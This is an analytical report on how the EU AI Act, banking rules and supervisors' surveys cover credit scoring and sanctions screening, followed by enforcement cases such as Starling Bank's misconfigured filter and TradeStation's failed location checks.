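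A bank can't avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee approve each decision or by splitting a credit score into several linked modules. If it uses one model both to calculate capital and to decide on loans, that model is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks within a listed use, but never those that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do.

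The fraud exception applies to creditworthiness and not to insurance. It covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. The European Commission would leave these outside the high-risk class even when their output later feeds into a credit assessment. A lender could therefore reject an applicant because a fraud model wrongly flagged her payslip as forged, and that model would never have gone through conformity assessment.

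Sanctions screening and anti-money-laundering tools fall outside the high-risk class. Anti-money-laundering tools do not judge creditworthiness, so they don't need the fraud exception. In the Commission's view, that exception does not cover them anyway, because money laundering is not financial fraud. Sanctions screening is not high-risk because the list in Annex III is exhaustive and has no entry for it. The law enforcement entries cover systems for the police and similar authorities, or for firms acting on their behalf, whereas a bank screens customers to meet its own legal duties. Conventional filters that only follow rules written by people do not count as AI under the Act.

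The omission fits the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A filter puts at risk the rights of the innocent customers it flags, who may lose access to their accounts, but it does not harm a designated person by missing them. If lawmakers added screening to Annex III, a provider's risk assessment would naturally start with false alerts, and a filter that raised none would look safe even if it missed designated people.

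### Dates, standards and the exemption for older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for systems listed in Annex III, including both financial uses, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. It set the date for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, at 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

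European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, the system of a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which can shift the burden of proof. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the first of these standards, a draft on quality management called prEN 18286, was still out for public comment and the Journal had not cited it. A provider can assess a credit-scoring system without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself how accurate the system must be. A quality-management standard won't settle that, because it covers a company's procedures.

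Many credit scores may never go through conformity assessment. The amended Act exempts systems already in use on the starting date until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sells a score to one lender in November 2027 can later sell the same score to others without assessment. But a score can get worse while its design stays the same, as in Shelby's example of a lender that moves into a new customer segment. That lender's model would stay exempt.

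### A credit score goes through the procedure

Suppose a bank builds a new score that estimates each consumer loan applicant's probability of default, and declines everyone above 8%. The bank launches the score in 2028, so the Act applies in full.

The bank begins with risk management under Article 9. It lists the foreseeable risks to applicants, such as a score that treats older people unfairly, decides what to do about each, and repeats the exercise for as long as the score is in use. The resulting risk register describes the risks and the bank's decisions about them. Article 9 also requires the bank to test the score before launch against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, so the bank has test results as well.

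The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An account of where the data came from only describes it, whereas comparing it with the applicant pool tests whether it is representative and might show, for example, that self-employed people make up 4% of the training data but 15% of applicants. The European Central Bank found that only a few firms had adapted their data standards to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

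The technical file describes the score's purpose, design, data and limits, and includes signed and dated test reports and a plan for monitoring after launch. The bank must keep it for ten years. Most of the file is description, which is getting easier to produce. Researchers have already used a language model to write sample excerpts for AIReg-Bench, a test of AI compliance checking.

The Act requires the scoring system to record events automatically and the bank to keep those logs for at least six months. Before launch, the bank can only describe the logging or test that it works. After launch, the logs are observations of live use, but they record what score an applicant got, not whether she would have repaid. The Act also requires a design that lets staff understand the score's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and overrule or stop it. The procedure for doing so is a description.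 A count of how often staff overrule the score would be an observation of live use, but the Act does not specifically require one.

Test results should matter most in assessing accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The bank chooses the measure, runs the test and declares the result in the instructions for use.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues demonstrated what such results might look like. They trained a simple credit-scoring model on 1,000 records from a public German dataset and wrote five checks for software to run along the way. The software saved each result in a standard machine-readable format, with digital fingerprints of the data. They wanted to replace hand-written reports, which are often six months out of date when an auditor asks for proof. The lead author works for the company behind the software.

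The score passed four checks and failed one, on age. Its accuracy was 79.5%, against a threshold of 70%. But the data contain three bad loans for every seven good ones, so a model that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time, exactly the threshold. The test was real and the software recorded it properly, but it could hardly have caught a score that failed to separate good loans from bad.

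The gender check shows a different weakness. The paper reports a ratio of 0.818 between women's and men's outcomes, which passes a threshold of 0.80. But it also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.787, which fails. Those rates match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad risks. The same calculation on good risks gives 0.90, which passes. A digital fingerprint proves that nobody altered the data afterwards, but a supervisor would still have to find out what the software had counted.

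The bank also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies on design, testing, data, record-keeping and who answers for what. These are descriptions. With them in place, it reaches the conformity assessment itself. For a credit score the procedure is internal control under Annex VI, in which no outside body takes part. It has three checks:

1. The bank verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
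2. It examines the technical file to decide whether the score meets them.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring plan are consistent with the file.

The bank can do all three without running the score again, so the assessment may add no new evidence about how the score performs. For some biometric systems, the provider may have to use an outside organisation called a notified body, which also works mainly from the file but can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

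The bank then signs an EU declaration of conformity, an attestation, and enters the score in a public EU database. The entry is a description that includes the instructions for use, so outsiders should be able to read the bank's declared accuracy. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for systems that providers themselves judge to be exempt from a listed use. Freshfields reports that the proposal failed and a lighter form of registration survives. Neither form covers a sanctions filter, because it is not within a listed use.

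As deployer, the bank must also assess and describe the score's likely effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use, and report the result to the authorities.

Observing live use becomes central only after launch, when the bank must collect and analyse data on the score's performance throughout its life, following the plan in its technical file. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply, to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

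Finally, the provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These reports cover live use, but only failures that someone has noticed and that are serious enough to qualify. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a credit score would qualify, but poor prediction of default probably would not.

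### How banks can use the rules they already follow

A credit bureau outside EU financial supervision must follow the whole procedure. The Bank of Finland explains that supervised financial institutions come under a special regime because EU law already regulates their internal governance. The table lists the main concessions.

| Duty under the AI Act | What a supervised institution may do |
|---|---|
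| Quality management system | Rely on its existing governance rules, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reports |
| Risk management | Combine it with existing risk procedures |
| Technical file and logs | Keep them with the records that financial law requires |
| Monitoring as a provider | Build it into an existing system that protects people equally well |
| Monitoring as a deployer | Meet the duty by complying with its governance rules |
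| Serious incidents | Report only breaches of fundamental rights, if it already has equivalent reporting duties |

The concession to deployers could weaken the evidence most. A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor can meet its duty to monitor the scoring system by following general governance rules, and a supervisor may check compliance with those rules by reading committee minutes. But the banking rules are sometimes more specific than the Act. In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, said that banks using automated credit models should regularly assess the quality of the output, including by back-testing. This applies regardless of what the AI Act exempts those banks from.

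The EBA compared the AI Act with existing law for banks and payment firms and reported the results to the Commission in a letter, according to Linklaters. Its conclusions, published in November 2025, were that the two sets of rules are complementary, with no significant contradictions, and that it had no immediate need to issue new guidelines, though banks might have to do some work to fit the two together. Because the EBA compared legal texts, its findings can show that a duty in the Act has a counterpart in banking law, but not whether banks carry out either one effectively.

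Financial supervisors will generally act as market surveillance authorities under the Act, enforcing it at the institutions they already oversee. A member state may appoint a different body if it ensures coordination. Authorities that oversee banks in the euro area's joint supervisory system must report any relevant information to the European Central Bank. In 2026, the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, but left financial supervisors responsible for those that financial institutions provide.

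This arrangement is useful because a banking supervisor already receives figures on loan losses and can compare them with the accuracy that the bank declared, whereas an authority that enforced only the AI Act would see only the declaration. The supervisor can also demand the data used to train and test the score, and can obtain the source code if it is necessary for judging conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

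### Can self-assessment reveal a score that does not work?

Critics of self-assessment can argue that it will never expose an ineffective system, because the same bank chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, writes and checks the file, and signs the declaration. If the bank has set a threshold too low in good faith, as in the demonstration where approving everyone would have scored 70%, nothing in Annex VI requires anyone to notice.

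Defenders of the Act can reply that Annex VI is only one part of it. After launch, a system is also subject to monitoring, logging, complaints and supervision, and a bank that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Experience cannot yet settle the argument, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. But a hypothetical case shows which errors these later checks could find.

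The defenders are right about scores that underpredict defaults among accepted applicants. Suppose the bank accepts 8,000 of 10,000 applicants in a year. If far more of those 8,000 default than the score predicted, back-testing will expose the error within a year or two, and the bank will have good reason to act because it is losing money.

Suppose the score also treats the income of self-employed applicants as zero whenever a form arrives in an unusual format, and that 900 of the 2,000 people the bank declines would have repaid. Because none of the 900 gets a loan, the bank never sees them repay, and the default figures for accepted customers may look excellent. A sanctions filter's misses go unseen in much the same way. To detect such errors, the bank could lend small sums to a random sample of declined applicants or use credit bureau records to see whether they repaid other lenders. The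 Act does not specifically require either method.

The logs would help only if someone thought to look for zero incomes. Declined applicants might be more likely to find the error. Eduverse notes that people affected by such systems can obtain an explanation of individual decisions and complain to a market surveillance authority. These rights work better for errors in a person's data than for errors in the model. A shopkeeper who learns that the bank recorded no income for her will see the mistake immediately, but she could not tell if the model had her income right and gave it too much weight.

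A supervisor has the power to find both kinds. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also ask the supervisor to organise a technical test if the documents don't settle whether an infringement has occurred. Under Article 82, the supervisor can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. Lawmakers evidently accepted that a system could meet every requirement and still cause harm. But the Act lets the supervisor decide when to investigate, and it has little reason to do so when the file is complete and the default figures are good.

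The critics therefore overstate their case, since a pre-launch test with a demanding threshold can expose a bad score and monitoring can expose excess defaults. The Commission has the power to bring in a notified body for credit scores. Doing so would help with weak thresholds, because an outsider might refuse to accept them. It would not by itself help with the 900, because an outsider working from the bank's own loan records would have no outcomes for them either.

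### The EU rules that reach sanctions screening

The EBA sets the most detailed EU expectations for sanctions screening. In November 2024 it published two sets of guidelines on restrictive measures, the EU's term for sanctions, and both have applied since 30 December 2025. One sets out how financial institutions within the EBA's remit should govern sanctions compliance, beginning with an assessment of their exposure. The other applies to firms that carry out payment or crypto transfers, including banks, and covers the screening system itself. Both apply whether or not the software is AI, so they cover the fixed-rule filters that SR 26-2 and the AI Act mostly leave out.

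The second set covers much of the screening chain. To address coverage failures, firms must keep their lists up to date, decide which data to screen, and look beyond the customer to the people who own or act for it. For detection, they must calibrate the filter to catch designated persons without overwhelming analysts with false alerts, and test it regularly. The set also includes expectations for analysing alerts and for outsourcing, which does not relieve the firm of responsibility.

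The testing requirement is the most likely to show whether a filter works, but the guidelines do not specify how many names to plant, which spelling variants to include or what detection rate is good enough. A firm could test with names copied exactly from the list already loaded in its filter and record a perfect score. That test would miss both weak fuzzy matching and a fault like Starling Bank's, where most of the official list was missing from the filter. Testing with altered spellings of names from the full official list would catch both.

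The guidelines are also less binding than the Act. National authorities must say whether they will comply and give reasons if they won't. Firms must make every effort to follow the guidelines, but no one has to sign a declaration before a filter goes live.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding since January 2025. Shelby explains that it applies to the information technology that supports financial services, including AI. A bank must manage the risks of its screening software, test it and report major incidents. But the law mainly aims to keep services secure and available. A filter that runs without interruption but misses respelled names would cause no outage for the bank to report.

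From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow firms to use AI in customer checks but will require meaningful human involvement in decisions such as refusing a customer. This mainly protects people whom a screening system wrongly flags, because when the system misses a match, there is no decision for a human to review.

The Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time to investigate alerts. Since January 2025, firms that offer these transfers have had to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day and immediately after a new designation. During a transfer, neither the payer's bank nor the recipient's may check the two account holders against those lists again.

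The change removes a source of false alerts but makes each bank dependent on the other's filter. If each filter detects 90% of designated persons and they fail independently, screening by both banks would miss one in 100, compared with ten in 100 when only one bank screens. Real filters often share vendors and lists, so they tend to miss the same names, and the loss of detection is probably smaller. Testing each bank's customer screening still becomes more important, because the bank at the other end of an instant payment no longer provides a second check.

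## What firms say about their AI controls in surveys and interviews

Supervisors mostly learn how a whole industry applies such rules by asking the firms. The answers can establish that a firm has a policy, that its staff say they follow it, or that a reviewer has read the files or examined the system. Most published figures on AI governance in finance show one of the first two.

### Policies and monitoring in Britain

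The most recent British figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions.

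Of those 105 firms, 94% said they had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic system reviews and leakage testing, which usually means checking whether a system reveals confidential data. So at least 44% of the firms, or about 46, had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring. The share would be higher if some firms monitor without having a policy.

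A firm that monitors its AI may still be measuring the wrong thing. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms, 88% of those using AI reported measures in a single category covering accuracy, precision, recall and sensitivity. Precision is the share of alerts that prove true. Recall and sensitivity both mean the detection rate, the share of true matches that the system flags. A sanctions team can work out precision from its alert records, but not the detection rate. Because the published figure combines these measures, it doesn't show how many firms know what their systems miss.

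In the same survey, 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. An agent that closes a sanctions alert whenever the dates of birth differ would probably belong in the second group, so the 2% figure is poor evidence that people still make the important screening decisions.

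The survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Firms with little to show may have stayed away or skipped the detailed part. About 99 firms reported having a policy. The share among all 196 firms would be 50% if none of the 91 that did not complete the full survey had one, and 97% if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, but it cannot be determined from the survey. The regulators described the results as evidence about the participating firms and warned against comparing them directly with earlier editions.

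### Relying on the supplier's word

Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times. If both figures refer to the same firms, at least 57% rely mainly on suppliers' assurances without claiming to understand the systems in depth.

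In 2024, 46% of firms reported a partial understanding of their AI and 34% a complete one. That question covered all the AI a firm used, including systems it had built itself, so the fall from 34% to 24% does not show that understanding declined. In the same survey, third parties supplied 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, the part of a firm most likely to run screening and monitoring, compared with a third of AI uses overall.

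The roughly 140 firms that the FCA spoke to during 2025 found it hard to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). Participants at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) said that AI suppliers' uneven knowledge of financial firms' compliance requirements slowed contract negotiations. Several suggested that the Bank bring suppliers and financial firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers.

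The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a related gap among supervisors. Its May 2025 report on AI in financial services drew on agency documents, published studies, and interviews with regulators, firms and consumer groups. The office found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, had no authority to examine their technology suppliers and that its model risk guidance was too limited. It asked Congress to consider granting that authority and recommended that the agency broaden its guidance. Without the authority, an examiner who doubts a supplier's claim has to ask the credit union, which may have no information beyond that claim.

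### Reviews that went beyond a questionnaire

In October 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published *Beware the gap* (REP 798), a thematic review of AI at 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. Together, the firms had 624 uses of AI in operation or development in December 2023. ASIC also met 12 of the firms in June 2024 to discuss how they handled risks to consumers.

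ASIC looked at what firms' AI policies covered. Only 12 of the 23 firms had policies that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as accessibility, and only 10 had policies on telling consumers about the use of AI. ASIC would have missed these gaps if it had asked only whether each firm had an AI policy. It was particularly worried about firms that were adopting AI faster than they updated their governance. But it did not publish tests of the AI systems, so its findings cover only what firms wrote and told it. A firm's policies, or lack of them, don't show whether its models are fair.

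The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed AI model risk management at selected banks in mid-2024 and published its observations that December. It found that most of the banks required independent validation of higher-risk AI before launch, while peer review could be enough for lower-risk systems. The paper was meant to spread good practice, and it did not include detection rates or figures on how often validation had stopped a launch. It therefore describes how careful banks organise their controls but gives little evidence of whether those controls catch faults.

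The FCA's *AI in financial services* (19 October 2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice. Some come from the FCA's AI Lab, whose schemes include live testing of firms' AI, so they may be based on closer observation of working systems than a questionnaire allows. However, the examples do not show how common each practice is.

| Source | Whether a policy exists | Whether staff say it is followed | Whether reviewers checked |
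|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England survey, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for some practices | No |
| ASIC, 2024 | Yes, including what it covers | Partly, in meetings | Policies, but no published system tests |
| Singapore's review, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Banks' practices, but no published system tests |
| US Government Accountability Office, 2025 | Yes, for supervisors' rules | Partly, in interviews | Agency documents, not firms' systems |

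The Australian and Singaporean reviews are also two years old, and they predate the spread of agents that British firms reported in 2026.

### What twenty practitioners said

Interviews can clarify what a firm means when it ticks a box. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. Ten worked at commercial banks, including four at the same bank, and five worked at AI vendors. The rest came from consultancies, development banks and an electronic money firm. Most of the institutions were European. The researchers found participants through their own network, social media and referrals. None of the participants worked for a public supervisor.

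Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed in order of importance, then explained the order. The researchers concluded that accuracy and compliance were both prerequisites, and that a system lacking either was a liability. They used the rankings only to prompt discussion and did not publish a tally, so the study cannot show how many participants ranked compliance above accuracy.

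The participants' explanations show why a tally of their rankings might mislead anyway. One project manager put compliance first because it was "a given anyhow", while others ranked it low for much the same reason. Another project manager put it last because the prototype already restricted the information it could provide. One participant regarded accuracy as secondary because the models his bank was allowed to use were stable and predictable, so he considered it solved. People may therefore rank something low because they neglect it or because they are confident about it, and their confidence may be mistaken.

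Some participants connected the two goals. An analyst at the electronic money firm said that a financial institution is liable to the regulator if its AI produces false data. That liability gives firms a reason to prevent errors, but mainly those that someone will notice, such as wrongly rejecting a customer who then complains.

A manager at an AI vendor said in the study that explainability was mostly for the regulator, and described using language models to write readable explanations from technical scores that show how much each input contributed to a result. An executive at another vendor warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed the need to check by hand. Without that check, a supervisor could receive a clear but inaccurate explanation of how the system made a decision. These are the views of two people, and the study did not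 measure how often this happens.

Participants' claims about the rules also need checking. Two project managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. But the European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in 2025, accepts machine learning for capital calculations if the bank can explain the model and justify its complexity. The managers may have been describing their bank's own caution, or the answers it expected from its supervisor, rather than the rule itself, though either would affect what the bank builds.

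### Failures that nobody can report

Self-reporting works well for finding gaps that firms know about. A compliance officer knows whether the firm has an AI inventory or a monitoring schedule and can easily say so. If half the firms in a survey say they do not monitor their AI continuously, a supervisor learns that monitoring needs scrutiny without visiting any of them.

Surveys are much less reliable for controls that exist but don't work. Suppose 40 of 200 banks have a filter that misses respelled names, 20 of those banks know it, and 10 of those 20 say so in a survey. The reported rate would be 5%, the same as if only ten banks had the fault and all of them knew and reported it. A supervisor could not use the answers to distinguish the two cases, even with more respondents.

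Comparing firms by their answers can make the more careful firm look worse. A bank that plants 500 altered names every quarter to test its controls will keep finding weaknesses it can report, while a bank that never tests will have none to report. If a supervisor sends examiners to whichever bank admits more problems, they will go to the bank that tests.

Evite and colleagues acknowledge that interviews may under-represent "silent failures", such as abandoned projects and unreported compliance tensions. Participants would at least know about these and could choose to mention them. Even a completely candid employee could not disclose a screening filter's misses, because the employee would not know about them. Firms also cannot report AI they do not know they have. In 2024, firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most, but they could not have counted those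 models in their answers.

### Answering one's own supervisor

Firms have reason to look good to an authority that can fine them, but British firms must also deal openly with their regulators, and knowingly misleading the FCA can be a crime. Outright lies are therefore probably rare, and generous readings of a vague question are more likely. In 2024 the British regulators gave firms a list of 16 governance measures and let them tick as many as applied. Over half ticked nine or more, but a firm could tick "AI framework, principles, guidelines or best practice" if all it had was a two-page memo.

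Surveys by other organisations have produced much worse figures. In the British survey of 2024, 82% of the firms using AI selected that item. In the same year, the consultancy ACA Group and a professional body for compliance staff surveyed more than 200 compliance leaders. Tech Monitor reported that only 12% had adopted an AI risk management framework and that 92% had no policy on third parties' use of AI. The difference may partly reflect the second survey's narrower term and its different respondents, who may have included many firms with little AI to govern. ACA also sells compliance services, so it has some interest in finding gaps.

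*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives two figures that need similar care. The first is from a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals reported no operational governance framework for agentic AI. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people annoyed by their employer's governance may have been more likely to vote. The second is from Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US securities regulator. Of 75 large money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 (32%) reported a formal governance policy. Managers have a legal reason not to invent a policy in this filing, but some may have a policy and not mention it, so 32% is best treated as a rough minimum.

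The low British figures on monitoring are more persuasive than the 94% figure for firms with policies, because firms are usually more believable when they admit a weakness than when they report a strength. Their admission that they poorly understand suppliers' systems is harder to judge, because firms that want the authorities to set standards for suppliers, as some roundtable participants did, gain from describing the problem as serious.

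Firms may also answer less candidly as supervisors become stricter. The British survey closed on 31 July, before the FCA published its examples. The law firm Latham & Watkins has since advised firms to compare their uses of AI with those examples and be ready to show how they meet expectations (*FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, LawFuel, 2026). Lawyers also warned, in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, of action over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 financial companies. By the next survey, respondents will know which answers the FCA prefers and that a bad one might lead to action. A rise in reported monitoring could then be due to better monitoring or to more carefully prepared answers.

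Supervisors can reduce this ambiguity by asking for numbers they can check. Almost any bank can truthfully say that it monitors its screening system. A supervisor can instead ask how many altered names the bank planted last quarter to test the filter, and how many the filter flagged. A bank that has never run such a test has to answer "none", and the supervisor can ask for the test file behind any other figure. In sanctions screening, the FCA has gone further by running its own planted tests, which can expose faults that nobody at the firm knows about.

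## Sanctions-screening failures in enforcement records

A bank cannot report a fault it has not noticed. Once someone notices, the authorities may investigate and publish what went wrong, including dates, settings and sums of money that surveys leave out. Their enforcement notices show how a screening control can run for years without screening effectively, and what reviewers were checking during that time.

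### Starling Bank's 39 names

Starling opened its first account in July 2016 and grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. Its written policy was to screen customers and payments against the sanctions lists of the UK, the EU, the UN and the United States. But according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting had caused the system, since 20 July 2017, to compare individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or lived in the UK. Those people made up 39 of the 3,088 designated persons on the British list, or 1.3%.

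The screening software ran normally throughout, but its coverage was inadequate. It compared customers with the sanctions list only once every 14 days, an interval set when the bank was much smaller, and it didn't screen new customers until after they had an account. Even with a complete list, a newly designated customer could have moved money for up to two weeks.

From 1 July 2022 to 30 January 2023, Starling's screening system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. Starling had no reports tracking the number of alerts over time, so nobody had to explain why there were none. It also had no formal procedure for testing the filter, at launch or later, and no record that anyone had tested it.

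A lack of alerts is much stronger evidence of a fault than a lack of true matches, which the FCA found at most firms. A firm may have no designated customers, but a filter that compares millions of customers with thousands of names should flag some innocent people with similar names. After Starling corrected the setting on 10 February 2023, it rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts in two weeks. The bank found that at least one designated person had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

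Starling also did not screen all its cross-border payments, and it screened the rest with a tool designed for customer records. It later ran 3,988,143 past payments through a new check, which produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. By the time the review ended in September 2024, Starling had found and reported potential breaches.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank settled early. The fine covers both the screening fault and a second breach. In September 2021 Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. Nobody had told the engineers who changed the bank's systems about this restriction.

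### What the earlier reviewers had examined

Several people reviewed Starling's financial crime defences while the sanctions filter was comparing customers with 39 names. In November 2018, an internal audit of the whole framework praised some areas, found significant gaps and recommended closing them within a year where practical. The FCA later criticised the bank for failing to convey the seriousness of those findings to its board or the regulator. The FCA does not say in its notice whether the auditors looked at the sanctions filter.

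The FCA nearly found the fault in its own review, which covered governance, policies, risk assessments, staff training and the identification of sanctioned people at six online and app-based banks. On 11 March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank's policy promised screening against four sets of lists, but that in practice the bank screened customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without other authorities knowing. The FCA told the bank to bring its policy into line with its practice and to assess whether it should screen against more than the UK list.

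Changing the policy to match the bank's actual screening would have made the document accurate without adding any names to the filter. The other request concerned foreign lists, so Starling could have met it and still not screened for 3,049 people on the British list. The regulator had described the symptom almost two years before the bank recognised it as a fault. In its 2024 notice, the FCA calls the setting a misconfiguration but does not explain how a risk the bank accepted in 2021 became a mistake it discovered in 2023. Starling's staff may have been defending a setting that nobody had deliberately chosen.

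In May 2021 the FCA required Starling to appoint an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in British law, to test its transaction monitoring and governance of financial crime risk, but not its sanctions filter. That year an independent consultancy correctly found that Starling's compliance and risk staff, its second line of defence, were not checking the sanctions screening controls often enough, but they carried out no such review until early 2023. In February 2022 the FCA also wrote to Starling and thousands of other firms, reminding them to screen against the latest sanctions list and to test their systems.

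Nothing in the notice indicates that any of these reviewers tested the filter with a known name. The second line finally found the fault in January 2023, within weeks of starting to trace the screening process from end to end. A much simpler check would have revealed it, because the official list had 3,088 names and the filter was using 39.

### A respelled name at Bank of Scotland

A filter can also miss someone who is on the list it uses. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group, £160,000 over one such customer. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) explains that a person Britain had designated in December 2020 opened an account on 6 February 2023 with a genuine UK passport. Compared with the sanctions list, the passport had one letter changed and one added in the forename, one letter changed in the surname,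 and no middle name. Such spelling differences are common when Russian names are converted to English.

An invented name shows how far such changes can lower a score under the character-counting method described earlier. Suppose the list has "Dmitri Olegovich Raiski" and the passport has "Dimitry Rayski". Turning one into the other takes 13 changes, ten of them for the middle name and its space, so the pair scores 43 out of 100. If the software ignored middle names, the three remaining changes would still give a score of 79, below a threshold of 85. OFSI does not describe the method Lloyds used, but it concludes that the system could not reconcile the spellings.

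Lloyds already had the passport spelling on a commercial list it had bought to screen for politically exposed persons. Banks screen for these people, who hold prominent public positions or are close to someone who does, because of the risk of corruption. That system raised an alert the day after the account opened. Thirteen days later, a reviewer searched the news and found that the customer was under sanctions, but misread the result and concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not explicitly tell reviewers to send every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team.

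The bank restricted the account on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account revealed who the customer was. By then it had processed 24 payments worth £77,383. Of this, £75,000 arrived after the review had begun, so the reviewer's mistake let through far more money than the filter's. Examining the two systems separately might have missed the problem, because the political list was working and the sanctions filter had handled the name as its design allowed. OFSI considers how effectively controls operate as well as whether they exist, according to its guidance *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

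### A daily check that happened monthly

MidFirst, an American bank, used a vendor to check its customers against the US sanctions list and believed that the vendor checked all of them daily. The US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) found that the contract provided for daily checks only of new customers and those whose details had changed, and for monthly checks of everyone else. MidFirst's own screening was also monthly.

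On 21 September 2020, OFAC designated two people who were already customers of MidFirst Bank. According to OFAC (2022), the bank's screening vendor flagged them 14 days later, after MidFirst had processed 34 payments for them. The gap could have been as long as 30 days if the designation had fallen on a different date. OFAC issued a public finding of violation but did not fine the bank.

Correcting the misunderstanding would have prevented little of the harm. OFAC announced the designations at 12:36 p.m., and between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon the bank processed five payments worth $604,000, two of them transfers between one customer's own accounts. The other 29 payments, made over the next two weeks, totaled $9,879. A nightly check would have stopped only those 29, which made up less than 2% of the total value. The sensible remedy was to rescreen every customer as soon as the list changed,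 and MidFirst introduced a manual process to do that in November 2020.

### Two broken location checks

Some sanctions apply to whole territories, so online brokers check where users are as well as who they are. They rely largely on the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and indicates its approximate location. TradeStation, a Florida broker, had two location checks on its mobile platform. A firewall blocked connections from sanctioned territories, and a second tool checked the IP address again at login.

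The two checks failed for different reasons. In April 2018, TradeStation's new mobile software began routing every log-in through a US server, so the second tool received the server's address instead of the user's, which is a data failure. The firewall apparently compensated until 21 June 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. Over nearly a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4.4 million, for which the broker agreed to pay $1,110,661. A second check can hide the failure of the first, because a firm sees no harm until both have failed.

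TradeStation had a testing tool that simulated log-in attempts from places under sanctions (OFAC, 2026). The tool covered only the servers on the firm's premises, and the firm's internet and cloud providers blocked the simulated attempts before they reached its systems. A tester who sees an attempt fail may credit the firm's control when another company's control blocked it. To rule this out, the tester also has to check the firm's firewall log to confirm that the attempt arrived.

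The firm dropped the tool in November 2021 without replacing it. It had also paid for a daily message listing the attempts its controls had blocked, but an employee let the subscription lapse that autumn. Compliance staff did nothing about the missing messages for more than eight months. As at Starling, the lack of alerts was a sign of a problem, but nobody was responsible for asking about it.

Interactive Brokers, a much larger firm, agreed in July 2025 to pay $11,832,136 to settle what OFAC called 12,367 apparent violations. Its list of blocked locations omitted Crimea until May 2019, more than four years after the United States restricted business there, and the city of Sevastopol until June 2021. A software bug also let in some users from Iran, Cuba and Syria. Most of these customers had given the firm documents showing that they lived elsewhere.

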